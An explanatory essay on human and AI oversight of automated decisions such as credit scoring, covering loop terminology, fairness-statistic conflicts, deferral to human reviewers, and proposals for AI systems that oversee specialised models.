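# Whether AI could oversee more specialised AI, and when human oversight of automated decisions could end

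## What overseeing an automated decision involves

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials or employees once made, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Human oversight means that a person monitors those decisions and has the power to intervene. Consumer lending is one of the oldest examples. Credit scoring models were already more than fifty years old when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, issued its guidance *Credit Scoring Models* (1997).

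A bank that scores credit card applicants uses software to turn each applicant's credit history and other details into a number that ranks the applicant by risk, and the bank picks a cut-off. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains that some scores usually lead to automatic approval and some to automatic rejection, while certain cases go to staff for manual review. Bankers call it a low-side override when a loan officer approves someone the system would have rejected, and a high-side override when the officer rejects someone the system would have approved. The FDIC notes that each bank sets the cut-off to suit its own appetite for risk, so a rejection reflects both a prediction about the applicant and a decision by managers about how much risk to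 carry.

Overriding an automated decision can correct a mistake or introduce one. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* relays the concern that a credit report may contain an error which the applicant never gets the chance to correct. An officer who spots the error can approve a good loan that the score would have rejected. But the same text warns that subjective overrides may make scoring less objective and lead to unlawful discrimination.

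The bank's scoring model is a specialised system, or narrow AI, which means an AI built for one defined task. Many scorecards are so simple that few people would call them AI, but overseeing them raises much the same problems. A general AI can take on many kinds of task, including ones nobody built it for. The language models behind today's chatbots come far closer to this than any scorecard. Generality is a matter of degree, and it differs from skill, since a scorecard might well predict missed payments better than a system that can also draft contracts and plan holidays. An AI overseer is an AI that checks another AI's decisions and can flag, stop or change them. At the bank, it would do some or all of the loan officer's reviewing.

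Deferral means that a system hands a case to a reviewer instead of deciding it, and it happens only if somebody has built it in. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still decide the case because it has no mechanism for passing it to a reviewer. It lists the assumption that systems defer automatically as a common mistake. The applicant with the faulty credit report may be even worse off, because the score looks ordinary, and if it falls in the range for automatic rejection, no officer opens the file.

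### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's position in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces a decision. A human in the loop must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. The loan officer is in the loop for applications that reach manual review. A human on the loop monitors the running system and steps in on exceptions. For example, a supervisor might watch the day's approvals on a screen and halt them when the numbers look odd. Some people use "over the loop" to mean the same as "on the loop", while others use it for the people who set the system's limits and decide whether to use it at all. The second meaning is more useful, because somebody has to make those choices even when nobody watches individual cases.

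*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, draws these lines less sharply. It defines a human in the loop as anyone involved in a single, particular decision, which includes some people whom others would place on the loop. The definition does not require the person to be good at the job, because regulators often put people in loops without making sure that they are. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the system's task is defined. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to a requested floor, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

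Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, said on a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that organisations may have to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" once AI systems pursue goals over several steps and act on their own recommendations.

### One decision or the whole system

An officer reviewing one file can correct that file, but checking whether the model still works means looking across thousands of them. This requires testing before launch, regular audits, and the authority to change the system or switch it off. The OCC guidance is mostly about this kind of oversight. Bank managers had to validate the model regularly, review reports on how overrides performed, and act when the model's performance deteriorated, by managing the cut-off or developing a new model. Examiners had found banks applying models to products and regions the models had not been developed or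 checked for, and staff who lacked the training to notice.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from an interdisciplinary research seminar, distinguishes three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Findings from one layer can inform the others. A loan officer who keeps overturning the same sort of rejection has found something the model's developers need to know, and the San Francisco Fed reads frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system and the lender's policies no longer match.

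The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, since it offers the last chance to intervene before a decision reaches the person concerned. That is true for the applicant with the faulty credit report, but less true when a model makes systematic errors, because correcting files one by one leaves the model's fault in place and misses every case that nobody reviews.

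### Counting fairness

An overseer cannot detect some kinds of unfairness by reviewing a single case. Group fairness means that groups are equal on a stated statistic, which can be computed only over many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore give monitoring group fairness as an example of oversight that uses aggregate data, over days or weeks.

It is difficult to choose which statistic to use. One candidate is approval accuracy, the share of people given the card who repaid. Another is the wrongful-approval rate, the share of unqualified applicants (those who would not repay) who were given the card. Both sound like things a fair lender would equalise between groups.

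Suppose two groups each send a bank 1,000 loan applications. In group A, 800 applicants would repay and 200 would not. In group B, 500 would and 500 would not. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, so the wrongful-approval rate is 20 per cent. But approval accuracy, the share of approved applicants who would repay, differs. Group A's approvals include 720 applicants who would repay and 40 who would not, an accuracy of 95 per cent. Group B's include 450 and 100, an accuracy of 82 per cent. To raise group B's accuracy to 95 per cent without rejecting more applicants who would repay, the bank could approve only 25 of the 500 who would not. Group B's wrongful-approval rate would then be 5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group A.

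The arithmetic behind this is general:

*odds that an approval proves right = (repayers ÷ non-repayers) × (share of repayers approved ÷ share of non-repayers approved)*

If the ratio of repayers to non-repayers differs between groups, and the model makes some wrongful approvals, the groups can match on both statistics only if the model approves different shares of their good customers. In the example, the bank could give both groups 82 per cent approval accuracy and a 20 per cent wrongful-approval rate by approving 90 per cent of group B's good customers and 22.5 per cent of group A's. It would then turn away 620 people in group A who would have repaid, which also seems unfair.

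Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that such incompatibilities are common among formal definitions of fairness. One survey reviewed more than twenty definitions, some of which require a system to treat similar individuals similarly rather than comparing groups. No overseer, human or artificial, can satisfy every definition at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Some definitions are also hard to check in practice. A bank can calculate approval accuracy from its own records, but it has to estimate the wrongful-approval rate because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

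### What the reviewer is there to do

So far the loan officer has had one job, catching mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a human in the loop may be there to do, often several at once, and point out that some of them are not meant to make decisions more accurate. Applied to the bank and sorted by that test, the list looks like this:

| Job | What the loan officer does | Must the officer be right more often than the machine? |
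|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Overturns mistaken or biased decisions | Yes, in the cases overturned |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system breaks down | Only more often than a broken machine |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | No |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person, not a data record | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | No |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the bank has done something | No |
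| Friction | Slows the pace of decisions | No |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that automation would remove | No |
| Interface | Enters details and explains results | No |

To correct an automated decision, a human overseer may fix a plain error, adjust a sound general rule to unusual circumstances, or counter a bias that reflects the data accurately but offends social values. As an example of plain error, Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MIDAS system accused people of fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap can't be attributed to review alone, and review that leaves 44 per cent of accusations wrong is a weak safeguard.

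The "yes" in the table needs qualifying, because a reviewer does not have to be the better judge overall. Suppose the model gets 90 cases in 100 right and the officer, working alone, would get 80. If the officer overturns six of the model's decisions and is right about four of them, the two together get 92 right. The officer improves the result if more than half of the overrides are right, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. This becomes harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to find among more correct decisions. Countering bias is different because the standard is a social value, and a better prediction of who will repay does not settle whether the bank ought to act on it.

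The other jobs require different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An officer who gives genuine reasons must understand how the system reached its decision but, as Crootof and colleagues observe, doesn't need the power to change it. Respect for the applicant's dignity has a strong version, in which a human's presence matters in itself. In a weaker version, it matters because a human can listen, weigh context and let the applicant contest the decision. A machine that could do those things is easier to accept under the weaker version.

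Accountability is the job most open to abuse. A person can fairly answer for an outcome if they had the authority, information and time to decide, but they can also be blamed when they lacked these. Legal scholars call a person in that position a "liability sponge". For example, in sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact, leaving almost no time to react.

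People also confuse the nine jobs when they argue about oversight. Professionals who want to keep their posts have a reason to describe a warm-body job as a corrective one. Crootof and colleagues want the real purpose stated openly, since better software might correct errors just as well. Even if someone shows that the officer no longer catches any errors, the officer may still be doing one of the other eight jobs.

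### When oversight counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues' working definition describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". Signing every file would not count as effective unless it led to fewer or milder harms.

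They describe three ways of meeting the standard, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they must correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Synergy is hard for a loan officer to achieve, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The EDPS (2026) advises formal, fail-safe procedures where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones where it is low.

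A standard built on harm suits the corrective and resilience jobs best. It can cover the justificatory and dignitary jobs if an unexplained or demeaning decision counts as a harm, though such harms are much harder to measure than missed payments. The wording also defines oversight as human. The framework includes software as a support for the overseers, such as a system that alerts them when a measure goes out of bounds. But the test of effectiveness doesn't depend on who does the overseeing, so one could run the bank's scoring model with and without an AI overseer and compare the harms.

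Whether AI could take over the supervision of specialised systems is therefore two questions. The first is whether an AI could find and correct another system's mistakes well enough to reduce harm, which is largely a matter for experiment. The second is whether people could then stop overseeing the system. Even if the AI oversaw it well, people might still be needed, because the applicant may be owed reasons from a person, or someone who can answer for the result, and the law may require a human reviewer. Someone would also have to choose which kind of fairness the AI overseer should enforce, check that it was enforcing it, and have the power to switch it off.

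## The case for keeping people in the loop for fairness

A loan officer can correct a scoring model's mistakes only if they have information the model lacks or better judgment about the information they both have. The case for human review rests mainly on the missing information, because a specialised system works from a fixed list of inputs, while a person can look into anything that seems relevant.

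*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. An automated assessment might have only the marks to go on, but the teacher can talk to the student, find out about a learning disability or siblings who need care at home, and extend a deadline or set a different kind of test.

Something similar can happen at the bank. Suppose an applicant's missed payments all fall in the three months she spent in hospital. Her credit report is correct, so she has no error to dispute. But unless the scorecard's designers included a field for illness, the score cannot reflect the reason she missed them, however well they chose the weights. A loan officer can find out by asking her. The officer may still reject her, since someone who has been ill once may fall ill again, but the decision will take the illness into account.

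### Where specialised systems go wrong

A model can also give weight to things that don't matter. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a test of Retorio, a tool that assesses job candidates from video. The same video scored much higher after the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate. Interviewers have their quirks too, but most would realise that a bookshelf is little evidence of how well someone will do the job.

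IBM's Watson system beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it also answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed glasses frames that made a face recognition system identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Do Everything That We Can?* (2018), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, explained both mistakes by saying that AI systems solve problems very differently from people. These systems often pick up a statistical pattern that works surprisingly well, but their performance may plummet if the way the data arise changes, especially if somebody changes it to mislead the system.

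Judging the AI of 2018, Conitzer concluded that people remained unsurpassed for now in their "broad, integrated, flexible, and robust understanding of the world". He saw no clear path at the time to building broadly intelligent systems. But he didn't rule out breakthroughs over the following decades, and he admitted that AI had succeeded at *Jeopardy!* sooner than he expected.

Conditions also change without anyone trying to mislead. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that the people a system assesses may come to differ from those in its training data, so fairness measurements made before launch may no longer hold. Suppose a factory that employs much of a town closes. Long service there used to be a sign that an applicant would repay a loan, but now it is a sign that the applicant has just lost a job. A loan officer who lives nearby hears about the closure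 the same day, while the bank's repayment records won't show its effect until borrowers start missing payments.

Some systems are less accurate for some groups from the start. Canetti, Smith and Scheffler wrote in *Artificial intelligence must know when to ask for human help* (2019) that face-analysis systems from US companies did best on white men and worst on dark-skinned women, while systems from China tended to do worse on white faces. They blamed the training data, since a system usually does better on the kinds of face that are most common in its examples. A credit model that learned mostly from one group's repayment records could likewise be less accurate for other groups.

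None of this requires people to be better than software at ordinary scoring. Conitzer himself thought AI was well suited to tasks with standardised inputs and a clear measure of success, and most credit card applications fit that description. Banks already use models to decide routine cases and staff to review the rest.

### How deferral works

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, worked out what this arrangement can do for fairness between groups. In their setup, a model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and a second step turns the score into a decision. They assume that the scores are accurate within each group (groupwise calibration), so that nine in ten of a group's members who score 0.9 would repay.

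A bank that uses one cut-off per group cannot in general equalise both approval accuracy and rejection accuracy (the share of rejected applicants who would not have repaid) across groups. Canetti and colleagues prove that two cut-offs per group are enough, given a technical condition on the scores. The bank rejects everyone below the lower cut-off, approves everyone above the upper one, and sends the people in between to a reviewer.

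Take two groups of 100 applicants with accurate scores:

| Score | Group A applicants | Would repay | Group B applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 42 |

If the bank approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above, it approves 60 people in each group. In group A, 46 of the 60 would repay, an approval accuracy of 77 per cent. In group B, 38 would, or 63 per cent. The scores are equally accurate for both groups. The gap arises because more of the people approved in group B have only about an even chance of repaying.

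Now suppose the bank defers everyone at 0.5. It approves only people at 0.9 and rejects only people at 0.1, so approvals and rejections are both 90 per cent right in each group. This closes the gap without changing the model or lowering anyone's score.

### What remains unequal

Group B has twice as many deferrals, 40 compared with 20. Deferral delays a decision, and Canetti and colleagues note that a delayed loan may be hardest on poorer applicants, including those very likely to repay. A defendant may have to wait in jail for a deferred bail decision.

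The wrongful-approval rates also still differ. Among the cases the model decides, the bank approves four of the 40 people in group A who would not repay (10 per cent) and two of the 38 in group B (about 5 per cent). Among the same cases, it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the people in group A who would repay and 18 per cent of those in group B.

Canetti and colleagues show that the bank can remove these differences by deferring more people, including some with very high or very low scores. In the example, it could pick 20 of group A's 40 applicants at 0.9 at random and defer them too. The decided cases would then have the same mix of scores in both groups, and every statistic would match:

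| Among decided cases | No deferral: A | B | Defer 0.5: A | B | Also defer 20 of A's at 0.9: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval accuracy | 77% | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rejection accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 28% | 38% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful-rejection rate | 8% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| People deferred | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

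It seems strange to make half of group A's best applicants wait for a reviewer, when the model has a clear answer for them, in order to even out the percentages. Group A's wrongful-rejection rate also rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The bank rejects the same people as before, but the rate rises because the good customers it would have approved are no longer counted.

Matching the decided cases doesn't make the whole process equal either, because the reviewers' decisions also count. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, deferring only the people at 0.5 would give an overall approval accuracy of 92 per cent in group A and 95 per cent in group B. Deferral doesn't remove the conflict between fairness statistics that arises when groups repay at different rates.

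Real reviewers make mistakes, and any bias in the deferred cases is now theirs. Half the people at 0.5 in each group would repay. If officers approved 14 of group A's 20 and 20 of group B's 40, their approval rates would be 70 and 50 per cent, with no difference in repayment to justify the gap. In their article for general readers, Canetti and colleagues accept that deferral "concentrates" the potential for bias on a smaller set of decisions rather than eliminating it. This is still an advantage, because a bank can spend more time on each file when it has 60 to review instead of 200.

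Canetti and colleagues tried the method on the records of 5,278 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS software had scored on their risk of committing another crime. With two cut-offs per group, they roughly equalised both kinds of predictive accuracy while deferring fewer than 20 per cent of cases, though the rule was much stricter for black defendants. Equalising the two error rates as well meant deferring about 25 to 36 per cent, depending on which group's cases they deferred. One version deferred the cases of two-thirds of the white defendants and none of the black defendants.

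The exercise used old records, and no reviewer decided the deferred cases, so it measures how much work deferral would create for people but not how well they would do it.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

This arithmetic holds only if the scores are accurate. Suppose only 14 of group B's 20 applicants at 0.9 would repay. Deferring the people at 0.5 to reviewers would then leave approval accuracy at 90 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B, and the reviewers would never see the misjudged applicants, whose scores were high enough to avoid review.

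*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports a similar problem in systems that decline to decide when their confidence falls below a threshold. Abstaining raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups, especially where a system relied on misleading correlations. Even on datasets where every group gained, the groups that already had high accuracy gained most. Closing the gaps in the underlying model also reduced the disparities after abstention, which suggests that a bank should repair its model before it relies on deferral.

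The woman who was in hospital may never reach an officer either, because she may well fall in the range for automatic rejection, like the applicant with the faulty credit report. Deferral by score sends officers the cases that are uncertain on the listed inputs, but the best argument for human review is that people can consider facts outside the list, and those can occur at any score. To find them, a bank would also need to let rejected applicants appeal to a person, or have officers review a random sample of confident decisions.

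The mix of cases a system defers to people may affect how they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examines learning to defer, a set of methods that train a system to choose which cases to hand to people. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, these methods tend to defer a disproportionate share of the rare cases. If most of a bank's applicants repay, the officers reviewing deferred cases would see an unusually high share who won't, and might come to expect everyone to default. The paper challenges the common assumption that people are equally accurate whatever mix of cases they receive.

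Researchers have seldom tested fairness and deferral together, at least in medicine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that the standard tests in medical imaging assess either fairness or collaboration with clinicians, but not both.

### Why fairness resists a formula

The bank had to decide which statistics to equalise before it could defer anyone. A second argument for human review is that nobody can write a rule that makes such choices correctly in every case.

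*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) bases this argument on EU discrimination law. A person who claims discrimination must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The accused organisation can then try to justify its practice. But the legislation does not fix who counts as being in a similar situation or how large a gap is too large. In a hiring case, the comparison group might be all applicants, only the qualified ones, or everyone who saw the advertisement. Judges settle these points case by case, looking at the kind of harm, the group affected and the history behind the disparity. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and argue that lawmakers intended the flexibility.

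A dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, shows why the choice of comparison matters. In 1973 the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. However, women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In data from six departments, women made up 32 per cent of the people admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. Adjusting for department changes these shares to 42 and 40 per cent, which slightly favours women.

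Software can calculate both pairs of numbers, but somebody still has to decide whether the department is a good explanation for the gap, or whether the university should ask why the departments that attracted women had so few places. A bank faces the same question about income. A gap between groups may disappear when the bank compares applicants within one income band, but Narayanan notes that income requirements can themselves count as discriminatory where some groups have much more trouble getting well-paid jobs.

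Requiring a system to treat similar people similarly, without reference to groups, is as hard as making the system fair in the first place. Buyl and De Bie argue that this requirement needs an unbiased test of who is similar, and anyone who had such a test could use it to build a fair system directly.

A system can treat groups equally when each characteristic is checked separately but still treat combinations of those characteristics unequally, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. For example, a bank might receive equal numbers of applications from lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. If it approved 70 per cent of the lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men but only 30 per cent of the other two groups, a check on sex or skin colour alone would find nothing, because every approval rate would be 50 per cent. The bank could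 check every combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially as it adds characteristics, and soon each contains too few people to measure. Companies also can't test for biases that nobody has thought of. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker from an earlier study who said that you know you have a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online".

These arguments do not show that people are good at spotting unfairness unaided. Wachter and colleagues concede that intuition often fails with algorithms. A judge knows that a rule about part-time work may disadvantage women, but cannot tell by intuition whom a rule based on browsing habits might disadvantage. Victims may not notice unfairness either, since a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software treated other applicants. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that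 value judgments often remain implicit in the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice, as well as in fairness statistics.

Wachter and colleagues therefore want people to use statistics but still make the decision themselves. They propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of favourable outcomes with its share of unfavourable ones, after adjusting for factors such as the department in the Berkeley case. The measure gives the size of the gap, and a court decides whether the gap is lawful. Narayanan similarly regards fairness statistics in general as diagnostics that may help people notice discrimination, and thinks nobody should treat them as constraints for a system to satisfy.

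This is a strong argument against fixing one fairness statistic in code and leaving it to run. It gives weaker support to the claim that only a person can do the judging, because an AI that weighed the evidence in each case would not be applying a fixed formula either. Wachter and colleagues rule out such an AI on the grounds that AI lacks a common-sense understanding of contextual equality and cannot take account of a case's local political and social setting. This was a claim about what AI could do in 2020. They also object that, whatever AI's abilities, developers who by default set the threshold for illegal disparity lack democratic legitimacy.

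### What the case assumes

The case for human review assumes that reviewers use their broader understanding of the world well. An officer is free to ask about the missed payments, but one with two minutes per file probably won't. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system, or may lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Reviewers can also add their own bias. In an experiment that Buyl and De Bie cite, people who saw a risk score tended to rate black defendants as riskier than the software had, and white defendants as less risky. Some of these failings may come from poor training or too many files, which a bank could change. If reviewers did no better with more time and training, their broader understanding would be no reason to keep them.

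The other assumption is that no machine has this wider view. That was easy to accept when the alternative to the loan officer was a scorecard. But an AI that could read the whole application, follow the local news and ask the applicant about her missed payments could learn much of what the officer can. Missing information would then be a reason to prefer whichever of them was better at finding and weighing the relevant facts.

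## The case for letting a more capable AI supervise specialised systems

If loan officers are useful because they can find and weigh facts that a scorecard leaves out, an AI that did this better would seem to make a better reviewer. In steps, the argument is:

1. People make useful overseers of specialised systems because they understand the context of a decision, which those systems miss.
2. AI may come to understand that context better than people do.
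3. Whatever made people suitable as overseers would then make such an AI more suitable.
4. So the AI could oversee specialised systems.
5. So this reason for keeping people as overseers would lapse.

The first two premises fit what Conitzer wrote in 2018, though he did not propose AI overseers. He expected messy jobs that require an understanding of people, such as teaching kindergarten, to stay safe from automation for a long time, but not necessarily forever. A loan officer who calls an applicant to ask about missed payments does a little of this kind of work.

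### Where a critic can object

A critic of premise 1 can say that reviewers understand the context but seldom use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats human oversight as essential to the safe use of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks). But it also gathers evidence that overseers struggle to stay engaged and that long use of automated systems harms their critical thinking. A bank could take this evidence as a reason to redesign the officer's job or to replace the officer.

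Premise 2 should be checked with tests of everyday understanding, but "better" has to be defined first. An AI might understand ordinary applications better than an officer does but unusual ones worse, and a reviewer matters most for the unusual ones.

Premise 3 has the weakest reasoning, because a good overseer needs more than understanding. An accountant may know a company better than anyone and still be the wrong person to audit it, because she keeps its books. An overseer also has to be independent of what it checks, hard to mislead and willing to report what it finds, so the premise holds only if the AI has these qualities too.

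Even if all five steps are correct, they remove only one reason for human oversight. To conclude that people can stop overseeing, we would also have to assume that none of the officer's other jobs requires a person.

The argument therefore gives much stronger support to the weak conclusion that AI can help oversee specialised systems than to the strong conclusion that people can stop overseeing them. The weak conclusion does not need premise 2, because a program that understands far less than the officer could still compare ten thousand decisions overnight and list the unusual ones. The strong conclusion also depends on how many errors people would still catch that the AI misses, and on who would do those people's other jobs, so showing that the AI catches many errors is not enough.

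### AI Guardians

The fullest early proposal for AI oversight of AI came from Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and his son Oren, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) and its companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, divided AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, called AI Guardians.

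They argued that people could not do the checking unaided, not that guardians would understand the world better than people. Operational programs keep learning after launch, so they may stray from their programmers' guidelines. A self-driving car, for example, might observe that other cars break the speed limit and start to do the same. The programs can be opaque because a company keeps them secret, because most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, or because they are too complex even for their programmers to follow. They also make so many choices on their own that nobody could keep up with the changes in real time.

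*Keeping AI Legal* applies this to a bank sued for rejecting a disproportionate number of African American applicants. The bank had stipulated that its lending software must not use race or a stand-in such as zip code. The plaintiffs show that it rejected black applicants whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it approved. The court must then decide whether the bank deliberately had race put into the program or the program learned to use it, because the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The Etzionis thought no human expert could find out by reading the program, which keeps no record of its steps, so the court would need an "interrogator" AI to examine it.

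This overstates how helpless people are. A bank can keep a copy of each version of its model and a log of every decision, and a statistician can test both with ordinary software. Evidence that managers meant to discriminate is more likely to be in their emails than in the model. Drift is also more of a worry for a car that learns on the road than for a scorecard, which stays the same until somebody updates it. The argument is stronger for a bank whose model uses thousands of inputs and changes every week.

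The interrogator was one of several kinds of guardian:

| Guardian | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system acted as it did | Whether a bank's program used illegally obtained medical records |
| Auditor | Looks for bias or hidden interests | Whether financial planning software favours its developer's investments |
| Monitor | Watches a system while it runs | Whether a self-driving car is learning to speed |
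| Inspector | Reviews security programs | Whether anyone followed up a case of unauthorised access |
| Enforcer | Acts when a warning has no effect | Alerting the clients of a contractor that hackers keep breaching |
| Ethics bot | Guides a system by its owner's values | Investing only in companies the owner would approve of |

The two articles differ on how capable a guardian must be. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* compares guardians to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the system it protects. A guardian only needs to be capable enough that the system it oversees cannot outwit it. According to *Keeping AI Legal*, guardians will have to become smarter as operational programs improve, because human intelligence is unlikely to keep pace. Each may be right about different tasks, since a simple device can detect a speeding car but cannot judge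 whether a bank had a good reason to reject someone.

The Etzionis still argued that the people who build and use these systems should have ultimate authority over both the operational programs and the guardians, because those people are responsible for them. They also argued that every system should have an off switch.

People would have this final say over the system as a whole, but not over every decision. Under the proposal in *Keeping AI Legal*, a passenger could override a self-driving car, for example to help people trapped in a burning vehicle. But if the passenger then did something dangerous, the guardian program could overrule them and pull over. Anyone who disliked the guardian could stop using the car. At a bank run on the same principle, managers could switch off the whole system, but an officer might be unable to overturn the guardian's ruling on a single file.

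### One loan decision under an AI overseer

Suppose a bank puts a general AI in charge of checking its credit scorecard, and the scorecard rejects a woman who missed three months of payments while she was in hospital.

The overseeing AI receives a woman's loan application, her credit report, her score, the points each item earned and the bank's lending policy. The items used to calculate the score don't show why she missed three months of payments, so the bank also lets the AI question applicants. It asks her about those months, and she sends a letter from the hospital.

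The overseer then checks the credit report against her documents and reruns the scorecard, changing one detail at a time. Etzioni and Li recommend testing with hypothetical cases like these in *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, for example by asking what happens if loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. They would have a neutral third party do this, so a bank that tests its own model gets a weaker check. Changing the woman's address makes no difference, but her score passes the cut-off if the three payments are counted as on time.

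The test shows that the address alone did not decide the case, but it does not rule out racial bias. Changing only the neighbourhood leaves the applicant's job, school and spending unchanged, and a model can use these as stand-ins for race too.

The bank must settle in advance what the overseer may do with its findings. Ma and Nay, in *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, give each supervising AI one narrow check and a fixed response. Their example is a chatbot that answers questions about one area of law. If a question falls outside that area, a supervising AI sends it to a lawyer along with the chatbot's answer. Others end the conversation when they detect an attack or personal data. Nay runs a company that builds such agents, and the example shows how the design works without measuring how often the checks are right. A bank's version might look like this:

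| What the overseer finds | What it does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Lets the decision stand | Reviews a random sample later |
| A clerical error | Corrects it and reruns the scorecard | Sees the correction in a daily list |
| A relevant fact that the scorecard leaves out | Holds the decision | Decides the case |
| A result that changes with the neighbourhood | Halts similar decisions | Investigates the model |

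An officer receives the woman's file with a note giving the score, the dates of her missed payments and hospital stay, and the result of the rerun. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises keeping requests for human review short and clear, because long logs are hard to decipher. The officer still has to decide how much the illness should count.

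The officer now relies on the overseer's summary of the case, and may have no way of knowing if the overseer misread the letter or never asked the question. The letter is also sensitive. Etzioni and Etzioni imagined a bank's program that called in a cancer patient's loan after inferring the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements. An overseer that gathers context to help the woman could give the bank a new reason to reject her, so the bank would need rules about what the overseer may ask and pass on.

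The bank also has to decide which cases always need human review. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. A bank that thought only about payments would have officers check approvals, which put its own money at risk, and let rejections go out unchecked. The woman would then get no human review unless the bank also treated a wrongful rejection as a serious harm.

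### The argument from volume

A separate argument for AI oversight is that there are too many decisions for people to check, whoever would check them better. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* warns that a team which reviewed 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. The work this creates is easy to calculate:

*reviewer hours = decisions × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60*

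| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Share sent to a person | Minutes per review | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workload | 50 | 100% | 10 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the decisions, same care | 500 | 100% | 10 | 83.3 |
| Ten times the decisions, same staff | 500 | 100% | 1 | 8.3 |
| AI overseer screens the decisions | 500 | 10% | 10 | 8.3 |

With the same staff, the bank can skim every file for a minute or read one file in ten properly. The second option looks better if the overseer picks the right files. Suppose 20 of the 500 decisions are wrong and the overseer's 50 referrals include 16 of them. The other four are among the 450 that no person sees. If officers also read a random 45 of those, they spend another 7.5 hours a day and find, on average, one more wrong decision every two and a half days.

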